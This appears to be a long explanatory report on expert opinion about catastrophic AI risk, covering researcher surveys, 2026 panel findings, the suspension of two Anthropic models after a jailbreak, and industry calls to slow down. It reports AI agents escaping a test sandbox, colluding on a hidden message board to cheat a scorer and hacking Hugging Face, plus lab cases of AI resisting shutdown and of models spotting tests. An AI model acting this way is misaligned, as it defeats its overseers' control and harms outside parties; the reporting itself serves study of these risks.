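| Field | 111 | 10% | Do you agree that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks"? | 77% agreed |

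The AI Impacts and UCL questions measure different things, so researchers can seem frightened in the first result and calm in the second. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the UCL answers into categories, calls them a "clear corrective to the media hype". But a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry most about fake news, which is already here.

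The UCL team also split related fears into several categories. Besides the 3.4 percent who named existential risk, 4.0 percent worried about keeping AI aligned with human values and under control, 2.0 percent about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6 percent about safety in general and 1.0 percent about people losing their agency. One answer could fall into up to three categories, so these five together cover at most 12 percent of answers. Fear of losing control of AI was therefore about as common as fear of malicious use, the most common single worry at 10.6 percent, but nearly nine in ten researchers named something else.

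In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is real but that some people exaggerate it.

These results amount to majority support for the claim that future AI could be catastrophic, if "could" means a chance worth taking seriously. Field's 77 percent exceeds the 70 percent target in the 2023 forum post, though for a much weaker proposition. With only 111 respondents, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 69 and 85 percent. In the UCL survey, however, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or were about equal to them, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

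### How wording, samples and dates change the results

Some critics think AI Impacts' questions suggest the idea of extinction to respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". O'Donovan's team objects that asking researchers for a probability assumes they can foresee the future and hides how uncertain they are.

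AI Impacts' own results support the second complaint. Its survey put different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. One group gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10 percent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents evidently did not calculate their answers, so the 5 percent is best read as "unlikely, but not negligible".

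The UCL question has a different weakness, which is that respondents could name only one worry. The answers show each person's top worry but not how many people share a given belief, so they can't establish or refute a consensus on extinction risk.

Low response rates are a problem for all three surveys. About six in seven of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not answer, and they may have been less interested in the subject than those who did. O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people whose answers were analysed were about 4 percent of those invited. Cook and colleagues avoided this problem for climate change by counting published papers, but few AI papers take a position on whether AI could be catastrophic.

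Results also depend on which researchers take part. Field asked people to rate the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. These averages are rough, because the sample included only about ten safety researchers and eighteen people from industry, but the gap is large. A survey that recruited mainly through safety organisations would show far more concern. The UCL sample leans away from safety organisations, with 77 percent working in universities or research organisations. However, Karanam found that academics and industry researchers named existential risk about equally often.

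Finally, the answers go out of date quickly. The UCL survey closed in July 2024, and O'Donovan's team published this analysis 20 months later, in March 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would have become about 7 to 32 times longer between the survey and the analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had raised its expectations of AI's impact. All three surveys in the table are therefore better evidence of what researchers thought in 2023 and 2024 than of what they think now.

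### Can people always turn it off?

Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. One group sees AI as a tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should arrive soon. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that may resist control.

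AI researchers disagree most clearly about whether it will always be possible to shut down a misbehaving AI system. Overall, 35 percent of respondents agreed that it will. On a five-point scale, those who wanted AGI soon rated this statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8. Researchers who worry about shutdown rely on an argument called instrumental convergence. Whatever goal an AI system has, it will achieve more of that goal if it keeps running and gains resources, so a capable system may resist being switched off even though nobody designed it to.

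Among Field's respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should start by explaining their basic concepts. This might help, but concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The climate experiments are also discouraging, because participants learned what scientists thought but hardly changed their other views.

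Evidence on whether AI systems can be switched off has accumulated since 2024. The UN panel reports that, in laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. A sceptic can reply that researchers designed those tests to provoke such behaviour. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. The sceptic's reply is harder to make here, because OpenAI had not meant to let the agents out. They did no catastrophic harm.

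### What the panels agreed about losing control

The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 is the broadest agreement so far, since the panel's forty members include researchers from the United States, China and Russia. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions. It also found that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and at producing misleading results. The report warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

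More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February. They judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely a future loss of control is.

The panels therefore agree that nobody knows how to guarantee control, but not that control will probably fail. How much this difference matters depends on who has the burden of proof. The UN panel's finding would be enough to stop developers if they had to show that highly autonomous systems were safe, but it gives a government little basis for acting if critics have to show that a system is dangerous.

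The two reports are also less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned about extinction for years, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. He does not control what dozens of other specialists will endorse, but two panels with different leaders would be stronger evidence.

### The warning about an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, Bengio and more than 20 other researchers published a warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" and compress years of progress into months or less. The group included Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, all writing in a personal capacity.

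Stan summarises their evidence, some of which comes from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The researchers listed three dangers: society might not adapt in time, people could lose control of AI systems, and checks on power could weaken. In the extreme case, losing control could lead to human extinction.

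These figures show that AI is doing a growing share of the work, but not that progress is speeding up to match. If AI writes the code in a tenth of the time, researchers may just spend longer waiting for experiments, which need scarce computer chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) weighs this kind of evidence. Anthropic's researchers estimated that an AI model made them about four times as productive, but that estimate is likely too high. In a separate Anthropic comparison, the same model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

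Forecasts vary widely too. In August 2025, experts and skilled forecasters gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The forecasts concern different events, and Clark had nine more months of evidence. But Clark also works at a company trying to build such a system.

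The warning is still notable because Pachocki and Clark help run the companies whose work they warned about, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had expressed a similar worry in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Like the ozone scientists of 1986, the researchers agreed on an if-then claim, but they had no comparable models to support it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer, a computer scientist who thinks such self-improvement has become plausible, argues that the field does not even have clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes.

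### The strongest dissenters

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field. LeCun has long argued that human-level intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world and an ability to plan, and that language models lack both. He also thinks that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will build future systems around goals and limits that people choose. Many researchers used to share his doubts about language models. O'Donovan's team cites an AAAI survey of 475 people, mostly AI researchers, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun's argument about language models has weakened as models have started to do original research in mathematics. His view that people can choose an AI system's goals is harder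 to test, though the UN panel's finding on instructions counts against it.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way. Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that programs that improve algorithms or rewrite their own code do not by themselves demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". He is right, and the same is true of Anthropic's figures. The evidence is therefore incomplete, but that does not rule out an explosion.

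The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more complete alternative, which O'Donovan's team adopts. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity. They expect its effects to arrive over decades, because companies and institutions change slowly however quickly the models improve. People would use that time to add safeguards, and a system, however intelligent, would have only the power people gave it. They recommend making society more resilient instead of restricting who can build AI. This is probably the best argument against a halt, because it does not depend on AI remaining weak. Its main weakness is that automated AI research takes place inside AI companies, which adopt their own models very quickly.

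### Is a system now being built dangerous?

The forum argument needs agreement about an actual system, and none of the three surveys in the table included a question about one. The closest thing to an expert answer is the October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this claim was right.

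METR agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's judgement covers one company's models at one date. Because it rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it would become less reassuring as models became more capable, even if nothing else changed.

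Some researchers are far more alarmed. Klainerman writes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years. These are individual estimates, and nobody has shown that most researchers share them.

Williams's estimate assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, while some lower estimates assume that one or the other will happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe would be about five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill a tenth of the world's population, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. If officials did nothing because of the lower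 estimates, one of the assumptions behind those estimates would no longer hold. Some of the disagreement about AI's danger is therefore about how governments will behave, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

### Do researchers want to slow down or stop?

In 2023 researchers were split on how fast AI should progress. About a third of respondents to AI Impacts' survey thought slower progress would be better for humanity, and slightly more preferred faster progress. In the UCL survey the following year, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Many who disagreed may have been content with the existing pace.

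Field asked when people should build AGI:

- As fast as possible: 23 percent
- Soon, but not as fast as possible: 28 percent
- Eventually, but not soon: 42 percent
- Never: 7 percent

Almost half therefore wanted to wait, but very few wanted to give AGI up.

Opinion among AI researchers seems to have moved by November 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This fits the events of that year and is the best sign yet of a majority for restraint. But the figure combines support for a slowdown with support for a halt, and support for a halt could be small if most of the majority wanted a slowdown. How much weight the survey deserves also depends on how the organisers chose respondents and how many replied, since worried researchers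 would have had more reason than usual to answer.

Someone can want a slowdown without believing that a government could bring one about safely. People who expect very powerful AI also do not necessarily want to delay it. In the UCL results, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent compared with 1 percent), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

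Finke suggests surveying experts in the United States and China about the main AI risks and how best to deal with them, as a step towards agreeing on when development could safely continue. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but thinks opinions will converge as the risks become clearer. Such a survey would be more useful to governments than another set of extinction probabilities, because it would cover measures they could take.

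### Why a consensus is hard to form

Companies hold much of the evidence. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, which made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A university researcher who read only the public version could reasonably have reached a more favourable view. Atmospheric scientists, by contrast, could all study the same ozone measurements, including those that embarrassed the CFC industry.

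Many of the best-informed experts work for AI companies. Dawn Song, for example, co-wrote the September warning while holding posts at the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta. O'Donovan's team urges scepticism towards anyone with a financial stake in the technology they are assessing. But a panel without company researchers would exclude most of the people who have seen the newest models. Industry members can also make a panel more persuasive to companies, as DuPont's scientist on the Ozone Trends Panel probably did. However, AI companies have more to lose than DuPont did, because frontier models are their main business and CFCs were a small part of DuPont's.

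Panels also report more slowly than models change. The share of Anthropic's research that AI did with light supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, less time than most panels need to draft, review and approve a chapter. The UN panel plans to update its findings during the year and to publish short briefs on new developments. This should help more with capabilities, which researchers can measure quickly, than with loss of control, where they don't agree on what to measure.

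### Who could organise one

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to take on the task. The conference already brings together much of the field and organises the review of thousands of papers a year. He proposes that it start with small trials based on the IPCC's methods. He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that disagreement does not rule out consensus, and that a panel can in any case record where its members differ. He also rejects the view that the conference should stay out of policy.

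Researchers already care about NeurIPS's opinion, which gives it an advantage over the UN panel. It could also work faster than the IPCC, because governments would not have to approve its wording. But governments would find it easier to ignore conclusions they had no part in. Many of its papers and many of its sponsors come from industry, so it would face the same questions about independence.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters every month, so it can track how opinion changes among those who keep answering. The panel is too mixed to represent AI researchers, but NeurIPS could run a similar panel with a random sample of its own authors and put in enough effort to get most of them to reply.

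A conference or survey could establish how many researchers think that future AI is dangerous or that a slowdown would help, but not whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous, because most participants would never have seen it. To judge that, outside experts would need every leading company to give them the kind of access that METR had to Anthropic's unpublished examples.

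## The 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models under US export controls

In June 2026 the US government took about a day to decide that two new Anthropic models were too dangerous for foreigners to use. Anthropic took both offline worldwide, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models for hacking, not that people would lose control of the models.

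### From Amazon's report to the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that look like hacking.

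Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past such safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. At their urging, he then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, adding that he was worried about every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

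Officials already distrusted Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic had also given an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak probably triggered the order but was not its only cause. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied any link between the order and the Pentagon dispute.

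The two sides describe 12 June differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, and Sacks says that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order that afternoon at Trump's direction. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

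### How an export control shut out Americans too

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The requirement therefore covered foreign students in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

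The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute allows the Commerce Department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows it to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an item that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the statutory power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

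It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

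The government might answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it with effort. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, whereas the order covered Britons and Canadians.

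Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But Rozenshtein wrote before the letter leaked, and the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the legal question may remain unresolved until the government imposes similar controls again.

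An export control of this kind stops a company from distributing a model but does not affect most of its other work. Anthropic kept the weights, its American staff could lawfully keep using them, and the company could still train a successor and sell its older models. The main exception was its foreign staff, who also needed a licence. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting control would make it very hard for American AI companies to employ foreign researchers, which could slow development as a side effect. American controls also could not restrict models that Chinese companies had already released.

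### The technical evidence

Lutnick's letter contained no technical details, so most of what is publicly known about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and people to whom Anthropic showed it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic reported that when it tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write code demonstrating the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

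Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but outsiders with access to those models could check it. More than 80 security executives and experts, led by former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, soon signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to SC Media, they argued that Amazon's technique only produced ordinary code review, and that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Many signatories defend computer systems for a living and wanted the tool back, which may have influenced their judgement.

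The government's view of the models' abilities was closer to Anthropic's than to the signatories'. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and an administration official told Axios that no other model reached the bar it had set. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought Anthropic had made the government's legal case for it by describing its product as a weapon.

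The disagreement was about what a single jailbreak proves. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a small error will not let a dangerous one through. It says that Amazon's technique got only into this safety margin. An official could reasonably reply that if researchers got past the safeguards within days, someone else might soon find a more serious way in. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks. But the official's argument applies to every company. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

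It is less clear which experts the government consulted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He also said other departments had not reviewed the decision because no rule required them to. CAISI has about 30 staff and had roughly a day to examine Amazon's report. None of these accounts mentions officials asking independent specialists before they acted.

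CAISI and the NSA did judge Anthropic's fixes afterwards, and a US official told Axios that both found the early changes inadequate. However, Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought Fable 5 was well protected before the order, which makes the order hard to justify on technical grounds alone.

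### The terms of return

On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign staff and Anthropic's. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It got no guarantee in return that the controls would stay lifted. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but did not define what would trigger them or offer any appeal.

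Anthropic complained that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that would score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can others find it?

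This scale resembles halt criteria, because people would agree in advance which findings are serious. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first question. But companies are writing a standard for their own products, and it covers only misuse. A comparable scale for loss of control would be much harder to write, since researchers do not yet agree on what to measure.

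### OpenAI's restricted release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 that month. On 26 June it gave access to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected officials to vet every customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A week later the wider release was still on hold.

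The government issued no order this time. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step taken at the government's request and objected to making it "the long-term default". In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version of the model found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety framework.

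The administration wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile users got GPT-5.6, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). In practice, this put the burden of proof on OpenAI. The company could have refused, but it had just seen two Anthropic models suspended. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Critics quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) called the result an improvised licensing regime.

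### Powers to stop a model

In an executive order of 2 June, Trump directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licences. Ten days later, his government used export control law, which was written for other purposes, to withdraw a model that was already on sale.

The European Union has a law written for AI, the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

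The Commission does not need expert consensus to use these powers. A panel of independent scientists can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the European level, and it must state its reasons. The Commission can then evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. The Act allows a withdrawal on only the general condition that it be necessary and appropriate. The company has a right to be heard, which Anthropic was not formally given. The Act covers loss of control as well as misuse, but it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market.

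Days before the American order, Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for something stronger than the voluntary scheme. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which regulators must approve before sale. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Amodei thought that AI might later become more like nuclear material and need harsher measures, but he did not want to design them yet.

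Critics usually object that such proposals favour large companies. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025 over its earlier support for regulation, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted similar accusations against the new proposal. The objection has some force, because a large company can more easily absorb months of testing, and the companies with the most experience would probably help write the tests. Amodei's threshold would exempt small developers, but not a young company trying to catch up with the leaders.

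The improvised system may favour large companies even more. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the June order began with one company's private report to a cabinet secretary, and few start-ups could have reached one. Rasser wants Congress to create an independent review agency, with the burden of proof on the government. The agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency confirmed the danger in writing within 30 days. For a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's, the agency might have required only a patch and monitoring.

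### Restricting a release and halting development

Officials acted without any field-wide consensus, and many of the specialists who spoke publicly opposed the decision. A trusted company's report apparently influenced officials more than any scientific body did. The episode is therefore another counterexample to the claim that governments never impose a halt without expert agreement, if stopping a model's operation counts as a halt.

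The suspension is weaker evidence against the looser claim that governments want more agreement before more drastic measures. It was not a trivial intervention, since Anthropic was worth $965 billion and Fable 5 had very many users. But it affected two models from one company, users could switch to other models, and Lutnick could reverse it with another letter. A halt to AI development would have to cover every leading company, including the training inside their data centres, and would probably have to last for years. Officials might well want much broader support before attempting that.

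Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, speculated that people worried about human extinction might welcome the order because it could slow AI down. It might do this indirectly by making investors doubt that companies could sell their best models. But a restriction on release may come too late to prevent loss of control. The OpenAI agents that reached the internet in 2026 were working inside the company. AI systems that automate AI research would also do most of that work before anyone released them. A company that cannot sell its newest model can still use it to develop the next one, and will have more chips free to do so.

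## The 2026 calls from AI companies to slow down, and how governments answered

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models against the company's wishes. In September the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for slower development, and President Trump turned them down. An accident at OpenAI in July was a major reason the companies changed their minds.

### The Hugging Face incident

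On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got out of the test environment and looked for ways to cheat.

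OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents took no more than four hours to find a cheat that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

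The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so this looks more like cheating that escalated than a planned revolt. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. OpenAI could still stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, but it began to do so only on 19 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much that mattered.

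Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the outside investigation of its agents to the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators took no payment, but they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned remedies, so the public has mainly OpenAI's word that the problem is under control.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and began a narrow, voluntary moratorium. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which admirers called a "generational leap".

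OpenAI had also promised in its safety policies to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that line. As of late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The company had set this halt criterion for itself, and outsiders could not make it apply the criterion.

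### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. A copy from 28 July lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and the number later rose to 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

The statement's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It does not call for any company to slow down or specify a level of capability at which a slowdown should begin. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but did want the option of one.

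Individual signatories went further in their comments on *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that everyone had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that slowing down would work only if done internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

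People with such different views could sign the same text because its request was so modest, much as biologists who thought the danger tiny could accept Berg's short moratorium in 1974. The statement shows that many insiders thought the world might need to slow AI down and that it had no way to do so. It gave officials no guidance on whether to slow AI down now.

### The September warnings

Blunter warnings came in September. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

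Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety for a decade, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

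These people's statements came closer to what the 2023 forum argument requires than the surveys of researchers had. Pachocki and Hubinger were describing work under way at their own companies, which they knew first-hand. But the statements came from only a handful of individuals, and even by Hubinger's estimate, survival was much more likely than not.

### Amodei's plan and its supporters

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with more capable agents. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars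 of damage.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law stands in the way.
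3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models became critically capable. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He compared studying the danger in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the forum post's idea of demonstrating lethal properties in small "toy" systems had little chance of working when its author proposed it.

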